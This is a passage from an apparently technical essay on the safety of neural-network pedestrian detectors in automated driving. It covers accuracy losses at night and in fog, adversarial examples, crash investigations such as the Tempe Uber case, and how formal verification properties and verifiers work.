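| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 44.8 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 31.2 |
| DETR | 18.7 | 16.6 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 9.5 |

At night, the detectors' scores for people were 35 to 49 per cent lower than on clear days. Scores for buses and trucks fell by 73 to 91 per cent, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 829 people. DETR did so poorly even on clear days that its losses are weak evidence about other detectors of its type.

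Most errors were missed people. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the people on clear days and 36 per cent at night, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct fell only from 75 to 74 per cent. The other four detectors behaved similarly. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same tendency when they changed the background behind objects. This would be expected if detectors default to the most common answer, that no person is present, when their confidence is low.

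Misses have a further disadvantage for emergency braking because they leave no trace while the car is driving, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They studied YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A cut-off chosen to keep misses within 20 per cent on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Lowering it for night driving brought misses back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. SMIRK's developers allowed one false detection per thousand images. The figures are not strictly comparable, because SMIRK's target covers only pedestrians within 80 metres and Taylor and colleagues counted every kind of object, but the difference is too large for any choice of cut-off to eliminate.

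A change of streets and cameras can produce the same imbalance. In an experiment summarised by Taylor and colleagues, Oksuz and colleagues trained versions of Faster R-CNN on the nuImages driving dataset and tested them on images derived from another, BDD100K. At the chosen cut-off, one version missed 58 per cent of the objects, while only 13 per cent of its boxes were false. Detectors also miss small and distant objects on familiar streets, so the change of dataset cannot account for all of these misses.

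Some of the results favour the networks. Mahin and colleagues found almost no loss in detection performance for cars in snow, and the three YOLO detectors' confidence scores were well calibrated in all conditions. On average, the confidence of their boxes differed from the share that were correct by less than three percentage points, both by day and at night. This is better than the theorem about overconfidence far from the training data might suggest. However, the measure covers only the boxes a detector returns, so a pedestrian it misses does not affect the result.

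### Unfamiliar or simply hard to see

Darkness and fog remove information from an image. Even a detector trained on a million night scenes would miss some people whom the camera barely recorded, so a fall in accuracy at night does not by itself show that the network learned the wrong features. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy solely to the environment, but their clear and foggy images come from different collections. The detectors found cars, buses and trucks about as easily in the foggy images as in the clear ones, and some found them more easily, which suggests that the two collections differ in more than weather.

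Training a second detector on the difficult condition can separate the two causes. Its improvement over the first detector shows how much performance was lost to unfamiliarity, and its remaining errors have other causes. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Taylor and colleagues list, a detector trained on clear city streets reached an average precision of 23.4 per cent on similar streets with computer-generated fog. A reference detector trained for the foggy images reached 45.6 per cent. The foggy images therefore contained enough information to nearly double the first detector's score, so its weakness was largely due to unfamiliarity.

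### Failures next to familiar images

New weather changes the whole image, but an adversarial example is a familiar image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that changes the network's answer. Attackers find these images with nearly the same calculation that trains the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attack keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss while keeping each one close to its original value. Repeating this in many small steps is called projected gradient descent.

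Tiny shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Take a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values between 0 and 1, and a detector whose score is a weighted sum of these values with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights by 1/255, one brightness level, and lowers the others by the same amount cannot be seen to have done anything. Each change moves the score by only 0.00004, but all of them push in the same direction, and together they lower it by

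12,288 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.48

The pedestrian's score drops from 0.9 to 0.42, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 misses them. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. Near any given image, a real network built from ReLUs behaves like a single weighted sum as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so the example applies there too.

Eraşcu and Postovan picked three German test images for each of their three sign networks and set limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels. This gives 45 questions of the form "can any change within this limit alter the network's answer?" In the results of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the verification program α,β-CROWN found such a change for at least 14 of these questions, in under nine seconds each.

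Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. For another test problem in the 2026 competition, the designers searched for an adversarial example for each image by running projected gradient descent for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They discarded the images for which the search succeeded, and the competing programs still had to determine whether adversarial examples existed for the rest.

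Adversarial examples matter for safety even if nobody attacks the car. They show that good behaviour on a familiar image does not guarantee good behaviour on nearly identical images, so an assessor cannot assume that a successful test also covers similar inputs. The arithmetic also explains why ordinary driving rarely produces adversarial examples, since the directions of the 12,288 changes caused by sensor noise are not matched to the network's weights. Adversarial examples are therefore evidence that a failure is possible, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it will happen.

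### What better data and larger networks achieve

Engineers usually respond to a failure by adding training data, and this often works. Li and colleagues added foggy images without labels and trained their detector to compute similar internal values for clear and foggy scenes. Its score rose from 23.4 to 42.3 per cent, which closed about 85 per cent of the gap to the reference detector. An earlier version of the idea, by Chen and colleagues, raised a similar detector's score from 18.8 to 27.6 per cent.

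Both experiments trained and tested on computer-generated fog. Liu and colleagues tested a detector on RTTS, a collection of real hazy street photographs, where it scored 28.8 per cent. Training the same detector on their foggy images raised the score to 30.8 per cent, and adding a component that learns to clean up each image before detection raised it to 37.1. Sakaridis and colleagues improved car detection from 30.5 to 35.3 per cent by training on artificial fog, but they tested on only 33 real images. By these measurements, training on synthetic scenes improves detection on real roads, but by less than tests on synthetic scenes suggest. SMIRK's simulated test results should also be treated as overestimates of its performance on real roads, though nobody has measured by how much.

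Larger networks are more accurate in all conditions, but they lose nearly as large a share of their accuracy in bad ones. Averaged over the four bad conditions and all four kinds of object, the small YOLOv8n kept 73 per cent of its clear-day score and the medium YOLOv8m kept 75 per cent. Comparing detectors by these proportions can be misleading, because a pedestrian benefits from the detector that finds more people, whatever share of its clear-day score it keeps. YOLO11m, for example, was better at finding people in fog or snow than YOLOv8n was on a clear day.

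Pretraining on large, varied datasets has not consistently helped networks handle unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' larger, pretrained classifiers were more consistent than the smaller ones under some image changes and less consistent under others. Taylor and colleagues' detector was trained on many kinds of everyday photographs but still missed far more objects at night than by day.

### Predicting the loss

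An assessor could calculate a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data if the two were reliably related. Mahin and colleagues' results suggest that they may be. On clear days, the five detectors rank, from most to least accurate overall, as YOLO11m, YOLOv8m, YOLOv8n, Faster R-CNN and DETR. In bad conditions the order is the same except that Faster R-CNN ranks above YOLOv8n. A detector that is much better on familiar images will probably be better on unfamiliar ones too.

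The relationship does not hold when detectors have similar standard test scores. Eraşcu and Postovan's second-best network scored 95.28 per cent on German signs, about one point below the best, but beat the best network on Chinese signs by 83.90 to 81.50 per cent. Standard test scores were also a poor guide to how D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 would perform on pixelated images. Developers usually have to judge small differences, for instance when deciding whether a retrained detector may replace the previous version. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, so some of the smaller differences in their results may be due to chance in the starting weights.

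The assessor also cannot tell from a ranking how many pedestrians the detector will miss. Over the four conditions taken together, the detectors kept between 69 and 80 per cent of their clear-day scores, but YOLO11m kept about 100 per cent in fog and 46 per cent at night. An assessor can look up the loss at night but has no such figure for a condition that nobody has tested.

### General-purpose models

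General-purpose AI models learn from far more varied images than any driving detector, so testing them shows how much variety alone can help. On the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which cover tasks such as counting and tracking objects, multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) still show consistent weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares models answering directly with the same models working in an agent loop, where they can take several steps. On 387 tasks, the loop reduced the number of misidentified objects, people or roles from 181 to 147. But it barely reduced the number of cases where models mistook an overlap in the flat image for an alignment in space (from 102 to 101), an error that would matter to a car judging who is in its path.

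The errors show that training on very varied images has not made these models reliable, even at visual tasks that people find easy, although neither test measures driving. A driver-assistance system must also be right repeatedly, because it makes judgements many times a second. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time.

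### The crash in Tempe

Crash investigations show what errors do in a whole vehicle, where other software and a human driver may correct them or make them worse. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was almost 10 p.m., but the road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar.

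The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop, and tracked her until the crash. But it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

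The wrong classification was a perception error, but a design rule made it much worse. The NTSB explains that the system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", then predicted each object's path from its class and previous positions. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its previous positions. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, each change of class wiped out the evidence that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later, it used lidar data to identify her as a moving bicycle on a collision course. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow down gently. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was also switched off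 during Uber's tests.

Human supervision also failed, because the operator who was supposed to watch the road and intervene was looking down at the centre console, where her phone was. Fortune reported that she was watching a video, that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

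Herzberg was about 115 metres from the nearest crossing, and the system did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). These findings do not identify a shortcut or a gap in the training data as the reason for the wrong classes, so her case cannot be treated as an example of the two-feature detector missing a person away from the zebra crossing. They show that a car can hit a person even when its detector picks them up in good time, because of what programmers and managers decided to do with the detection.

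### Driver assistance in glare, dust and darkness

The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and that month it upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

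The alleged defect is in a system that Tesla added when it began to drop radar in 2021, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar environments. In each of these, the agency reports, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". According to Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described gaps in its data that, in the agency's view, may have led to under-reporting.

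The agency has not established why FSD failed to detect those vehicles. Sun glare may have prevented the camera from recording a usable image of the car ahead, in which case the fault lies with the choice of sensors, or the network may have missed a car that was visible. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still describes the defect as "alleged". In the letter, the agency requests results from tests in fog, smoke and glare, and material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency also notes that the drivers may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they had to take over.

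Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how easily such cases can be misread. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that weather played no part and that a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness were together likely beyond what Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time. This finding concerns the whole system and does not single out a learned component. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, the latter caused by overreliance on the automation.

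### How the five premises fare

The measurements most strongly support the premise that test images from a familiar source cannot show how a network will perform on images from other sources. One network's score of 96.45 per cent on German signs did not indicate that it would score 88 per cent on Belgian signs and 82 per cent on Chinese signs, or that a network slightly worse on the German signs would do better on the Chinese ones.

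That reversal also fits the premise that networks which agree on familiar data can disagree on unfamiliar data. The 50 copies of one classifier are better evidence for this premise, because they differed only in their random seed. The premise also applies to adversarial examples, even though a person would call those images familiar.

Accuracy losses are poor evidence for the premises about what training rewards and how many functions fit the data, because a detector that relies on a shortcut and one whose camera sees too little will both miss people at night. The evidence for those premises comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the features, such as the one with stars and moons.

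The crashes involved glare, dust and darkness, which every driver encounters. They are a reason to worry about common but difficult conditions at least as much as about the rare, unfamiliar inputs that, according to the premise, keep appearing on the road. For SMIRK, these common conditions are easier to address than every possible oddity, because its operational design domain already excludes night and bad weather. An assessor can ask how the car would detect that it had left that domain.

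## Stating the property to be proved

To prove something about a network, an assessor has to state a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the input specification and the output specification. Together they make a statement of the form

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

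Here f is the network, X is the input set and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the toy network, X was a rectangle of values for x₁ and x₂, and Y was every number up to zero. For SMIRK's detector, X should contain every camera image with a pedestrian on or close to the road, but nobody has managed to write down that set. Y should contain the outputs that report that pedestrian.

### Pedestrians in pixels

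A network receives an image as a list of numbers, so the assessor would have to say which lists of numbers show a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write the statement with its gaps showing:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and Φ is the condition on the output. The input set is missing because there is no exact description of what pedestrians look like in every weather, light and camera angle. The output condition is missing because the right output depends on where the pedestrians are in the image. A formula that computed their positions from the pixels would itself be a perfect detector, which nobody knows how to program.

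Describing pedestrians in words doesn't provide a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest that anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian. This leaves out someone in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. Almost every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but that description also fits other objects, such as litter bins. The words "leg" and "torso" are also as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They estimate that without a specification, engineers can use only about half of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, even if they can read the implementation.

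Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, consider it impossible to specify formally that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly. This seems right for camera images, but the correct behaviour of some other neural networks can be specified formally.

### Aircraft described by five numbers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of more than two gigabytes that assigned an advisory to each combination of sensor measurements. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explicitly stated ten properties of these networks.

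They could do so because each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities. These are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The system selects which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

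One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input set is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked. A pilot can see that the condition is sensible without knowing how the network works. The property is narrow, since two aircraft this close and this fast would meet in under a second.

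A precise property can still be the wrong one. Another of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. A violation of a third property revealed a real discrepancy with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. They could compare the networks with that table, but a pedestrian detector has no such reference.

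Some networks in cars also take physical quantities as inputs. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, verified a motion predictor for motorway driving with 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The property was that the network never suggests a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. Among networks trained on the same data, the largest leftward velocity ranged from under 0.5 to over 2.1 metres per second. These networks work with objects that another system has already perceived. Researchers have had to find substitutes for the property they would like to prove about the perception network itself.

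### Small changes to a known image

The most common substitute is local robustness. The assessor takes an image x₀ whose label is known, such as "pedestrian", and sets a limit ε on how far each pixel value may change. The property is:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, f(x) has the label of x₀

A SMIRK image has 1,082,880 values. If each value may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, the input set contains about 3^1,082,880 images, a number with some 517,000 digits. One proof covers them all, but they all look the same to a person. Suppose a pedestrian's dark trousers have a brightness of 40 and the road behind them has a brightness of 130. Moving the pedestrian one pixel to the left changes the values along the edge of the trousers by 90 levels. Even a limit of 15 levels, the largest that Eraşcu and Postovan used for their road signs, would exclude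 the shifted image.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, note that such guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points. They describe a variant, targeted robustness, that rules out one particular wrong answer. It might allow a pedestrian to be misclassified as a cyclist but not as background. To obtain larger regions, they also describe grouping similar examples with the same label and verifying a region around the centre of each group. This makes sense for data with a few meaningful inputs, but for photographs the centre of a group would be a blurred average of several street scenes.

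No useful classifier can be robust around every possible image, if robustness means that no small change alters the label. A series of changes of one brightness level each can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road, and if no step may change the label, the empty road is also labelled "pedestrian". Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness in terms of scores, which may differ by at most ε for any two inputs that differ by at most δ. To check this, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

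### At least one box

A detector returns many boxes, so "the same label" is not enough. The VNN-COMP competition includes a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and computes five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, or 845 in total. Its property, as Ladner and colleagues report it, is:

for every x within the limit around x₀, at least one box reports the same object with a confidence above the threshold

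*ROSAR* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in sonar images, uses a stricter property that requires one particular box to keep its class and to keep its score for containing any object above a threshold. The competition's property is closer to what an emergency brake needs, because braking does not depend on which of several neighbouring boxes detects the pedestrian.

However, the competition's property places no limit on false detections. A network that reported a pedestrian in all 845 boxes of every image would satisfy it for every pedestrian, and the car would brake constantly. The property's description also sets a threshold for the confidence but none for the position of the box, whereas Borg and colleagues say SMIRK has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. If an image contains two people, each needs a separate property. The condition applies to the network's raw output,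 so a proof does not cover the later step in which the software discards duplicate boxes.

### Changes with a physical cause

Pixel values rarely change independently on the road. When a cloud covers the sun, they all fall together. An assessor can describe this with one number b that is added to every pixel value:

for every b between −60 and 60, f(x₀ + b) reports the pedestrian

The input set is now a line of images through x₀, so it can extend much further than 15 levels without making the picture unrecognizable. If brightness changes only in whole levels, the set contains 121 images, and an engineer could test them all. A proof becomes worthwhile when several such parameters vary at once or a parameter varies continuously.

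Changes in camera angle are harder to describe because the new image depends on the shape of the scene. MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute what a slightly displaced camera would record. Typical displacements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The competition version converts each movement into a lowest and a highest value for every pixel, so the input set also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

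Salay and Czarnecki define a more general kind of property that needs no labelled image. An invariant is a change g to the image that must leave the output the same:

for every x, f(g(x)) = f(x)

A detector's output should sometimes change with the image, so if the whole scene moves ten pixels to the right, the box should too. These properties cover all images at once, but they only compare the network's outputs with each other, so a network that never reports anybody satisfies all of them. Salay and Czarnecki also list snow and season as possible invariants, but somebody would first have to write a function that, for example, adds realistic snow to any photograph.

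### Images from a generator

A generator is a program that turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. Serrano and colleagues trained one for a network that estimates a car's distance d from a lane marking. Their generator G draws the view from the car for any distance d and any angle θ between the car and the marking. The property is:

for every d and θ in a given range, |f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

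The generator takes the known distance as an input, so every image comes with the correct answer and needs no labelling. Serrano and colleagues divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and ran the verifier on each. It proved the property for 55 per cent of the cells, found errors in 14 per cent and reached no conclusion for the rest. The whole run took about 208 hours. Each counterexample is a position of the car, which is much more useful to an engineer than a pattern of noise. A second experiment added an input that controls gaps in the marking, and used a different network and a permitted error of half a metre. The verifier proved the property for 37 per cent of the cells.

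The images were black and white and 16 by 16 pixels. The guarantee holds for images produced by the generator, which Serrano and colleagues call correctness "modulo the learned decoder". If the generator produces poor images of worn markings, the proof provides little assurance about real ones.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a driving simulator as the generator. Let s be the list of settings for a scene, including where the pedestrians are, g the simulator and p the perception network. The network must recover the settings from the image with an error of at most ε:

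for every s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The assessor can drop irrelevant settings and require only the number and positions of the pedestrians. This would suit SMIRK, whose developers already generate their images this way. A proof would cover every position and speed between those in the 4,928 scenarios, but only eight human figures. Somebody would also have to translate the simulator into mathematics that a verifier can process. In Girard-Satabin and colleagues' example, the simulator is only a short script that places one-pixel obstacles in a black-and-white picture.

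### Properties of inner layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoid describing images altogether. They studied an Audi network that computes the next point to steer towards from a camera image. It should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends sharply to the right. To express "bends to the right", they trained a small classifier h that recognises such bends from the values n in one of the network's last layers. The property concerns only the layers after that:

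for every n in S, if h(n) says "bends right", the output is not "far left"

The set S comes from the training data. If the first of these values always lay between −0.1 and 0.6 during training, the proof covers that interval, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever the value leaves it. Cheng and colleagues used this method to prove that the Audi network would not steer far left in a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it would not steer straight ahead.

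The proof covers any image, however unfamiliar, whose inner values lie in S and in which h detects the bend. If h misses some right-hand bends, the proof does not cover them. h did hardly better than chance at detecting vehicles in the next lane, probably because the late layers no longer contained that information. A pedestrian detector could have the same problem. If its early layers miss a pedestrian, the later ones may hold the ordinary values of an empty road, in which case neither h nor the monitor will respond.

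The condition can also come from a separate network. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a second network g recognises stop signs, and the property is that the driving network brakes for every image in which g finds one. The paper recommends training g on different data so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. Engineers can now write such properties in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language, because version 2.0 (2026) allows several networks in one property. But the assessor then needs a reason to trust g, which is also a perception network.

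### Properties of the whole vehicle

Traffic rules are about distances, speeds and times, so engineers can often write them as formulas. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey many examples, from a minimum following distance to rules about sequences of events, such as stopping before the junction if the light is red. For a car with emergency braking, the property could be:

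for every starting situation in S and every time t, the distance to the pedestrian d(t) > 0

This is what people want from the car. A proof covers every situation in the chosen model of the car, the pedestrian and the camera. But the car brakes according to the distance it perceives, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a well-known set of formal driving rules, acknowledges that perceived values can be wrong. Engineers can allow for a position error of 50 centimetres by making the car brake a little earlier, but no safety margin helps if the pedestrian is missing from the object list.

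The proof therefore needs some statement about how the perception network behaves. For aircraft landing on runways and cars following lanes, researchers have approximated the perception network with a simpler model, simplified the network itself, or described mathematically how the camera forms its image (*From Decoupled to Coupled*, 2026). These methods are workable for a runway or a lane, which has a simple, known shape.

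### From a day image to a night image

Each of these properties relies on known images or on a model of how images arise. An assessor who has only daytime images but wants a proof that includes the night might first think of increasing ε until the night image falls within the limit.

A pedestrian's coat might have a brightness of 180 by day, in front of a road with a brightness of 100. At night the values might be 30 and 10. The coat darkens by 150 levels, so ε must be at least 150 to cover the night image. But ε = 40 already allows an image in which the coat darkens to 140 and the road brightens to 140, which makes the pedestrian disappear into the background. A correct detector would report nobody in that image, yet the property requires it to report a pedestrian, so the property is already wrong at an ε far too small to cover the night image.

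Cheng and colleagues saw this with real networks. When they let every pixel take any value, the verifier always found counterexamples. Experts rejected these images, some of which had no texture, as too far from anything a camera would record.

Formulas and generators that change the pixels together avoid this problem, but they produce only the night conditions that people built into them. Dimming a daytime photograph adds no headlights, reflections or sensor noise. The person with a disco ball whom May Mobility's chief executive described is in the input set only if the generator can draw disco balls. Verification can show that a network handles every image in a set, including images nobody has looked at, but people still have to specify the set, and they can leave out unfamiliar inputs they didn't think of.

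### The dataset as specification

The dataset is the most detailed description of pedestrians that developers have, so it could serve as the specification. The simplest version covers all images within ε of any training image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this as the most common approach, since the set of realistic images usually has no precise mathematical definition. It adds that datasets can contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a specification, and argues for a language that can refer to them. Such a language would make the specification easier to write, but it would not enlarge the regions around the images. An image of the same pedestrian one pixel further left would still be outside these regions unless another training image shows the pedestrian there.

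In a 2017 paper, Cheng and colleagues treat data as an implicit specification and conclude that engineers must validate it as they would any other specification, for example by checking that the training examples contain no risky driving. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases. A network that had merely memorised the training set would satisfy it perfectly. Salay and Czarnecki are right for the purpose of proof, but the advice to validate the data is still sound. They too want requirements for datasets, with better coverage of the inputs where an error would be most dangerous.

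Engineers can check requirements on a dataset even when they cannot specify the task. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a system that detects runways, translating limits on the aircraft's operation into properties of the images. The requirements in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) include completeness and independence. Independence means that no information leaks between datasets, for instance from training data into test data.

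*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with practitioners, who had difficulty stating such requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and operational design domains instead. They also had trouble specifying edge cases and annotations. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) warns that poorly specified data and annotations make the requirements ambiguous. If one annotator labels a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another labels her as a cyclist, the dataset is inconsistent about what the network should report.

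### Errors that matter for braking

Whether that contradiction is dangerous depends on what the car does with the label. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a measure called incurred severity:

incurred severity = worst outcome of acting on the network's output − worst outcome of acting on a correct output

If the car is less cautious around cyclists than around pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist probably has a positive incurred severity. If it brakes the same way for both, the severity is zero, and the assessor can include "cyclist" among the acceptable outputs Y. This makes the property easier to prove without making the car less safe. But the assessor has to know how the rest of the software uses the labels. Uber's system in Tempe discarded an object's previous positions whenever its class changed, so a switch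 between two labels could be dangerous even if the car would have braked for either.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends deriving perception requirements from the risk of a crash. For each driving scenario, the requirements should state how far away the network must detect a pedestrian, how uncertain it may be and how quickly it must respond. SMIRK's requirements include much of this, specifying distances, a limit on position error and a minimum of ten images per second.

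The most important requirement, however, is the limit of 7 per cent on missed pedestrians. The assessor cannot give this requirement to a verifier of the kind described here, because such a verifier checks statements about every x in X, while a percentage allows exceptions and has meaning only for a particular population of images. The assessor can instead choose narrower properties, such as local robustness around selected images of pedestrians near the car, and then judge how much a proof of them contributes to the 7 per cent target.

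## Computing a proof: how neural network verifiers work

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, and tries either to prove the property or to find an input that violates it. A very small network is enough to show how these programs work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it has two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. This holds because at least one of the ReLUs is always zero and the other is at most 1. A person can see this at a glance here, but not in a network with thousands of ReLUs, so a verifier has to calculate the answer.

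Local robustness of a pedestrian detector poses the same kind of question. Yang and Rinard, in their MIT lecture slides *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, turn it into a series of optimisation problems. For each wrong label, the verifier looks for the smallest value, anywhere in the input set, of the right label's score minus the wrong label's score. If all these minimum differences are above zero, no permitted change to the image can change the detector's answer. The verifier therefore only has to bound one of these differences at a time.

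### Intervals, lines and halves

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. −x has the same range as x, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, so it doesn't prove the property. The range is correct but too wide, because its upper end combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = −1. Interval arithmetic is fast because it needs only a few matrix operations per layer, but it doesn't track how values depend on each other, and in a deep network the resulting error usually grows with every layer.

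A straight line can preserve the connection with x. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Splitting the input at zero also works, though it takes two calculations instead of one. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1. Interval arithmetic now gives y ≤ 1 in both halves, which together cover every permitted x.

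A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove or disprove every property given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are both sound, because the true output always lies within the computed range. Neither is complete on its own. Interval arithmetic failed to prove a true property, and running it longer would not have changed the result.

### Exact encodings

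The first complete verifiers described the network exactly and gave the description to a general-purpose solver. One way is to add a variable a₁ for each ReLU that must be either 0 or 1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the constraints, which for h₁ become

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a₁, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁

Setting a₁ to 1 forces h₁ to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces h₁ to be 0. The other ReLU gets the same constraints with −x and a₂. The verifier then adds the opposite of the property, y > 1.5, so that any solution would be a counterexample, and the solver searches for one. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, y equals x, and with the values swapped it equals −x. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, x must be 0. None of the four combinations allows y to reach 1.5, so there is no solution and the property holds.

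This method is sound and complete, but n ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers therefore first look for stable ReLUs, whose inputs cannot change sign anywhere in the input set. These need no 0-or-1 variable. To find them, the tool MIPVerify first computes quick, loose ranges for the ReLU inputs, then uses slower, tighter methods only where they could help.

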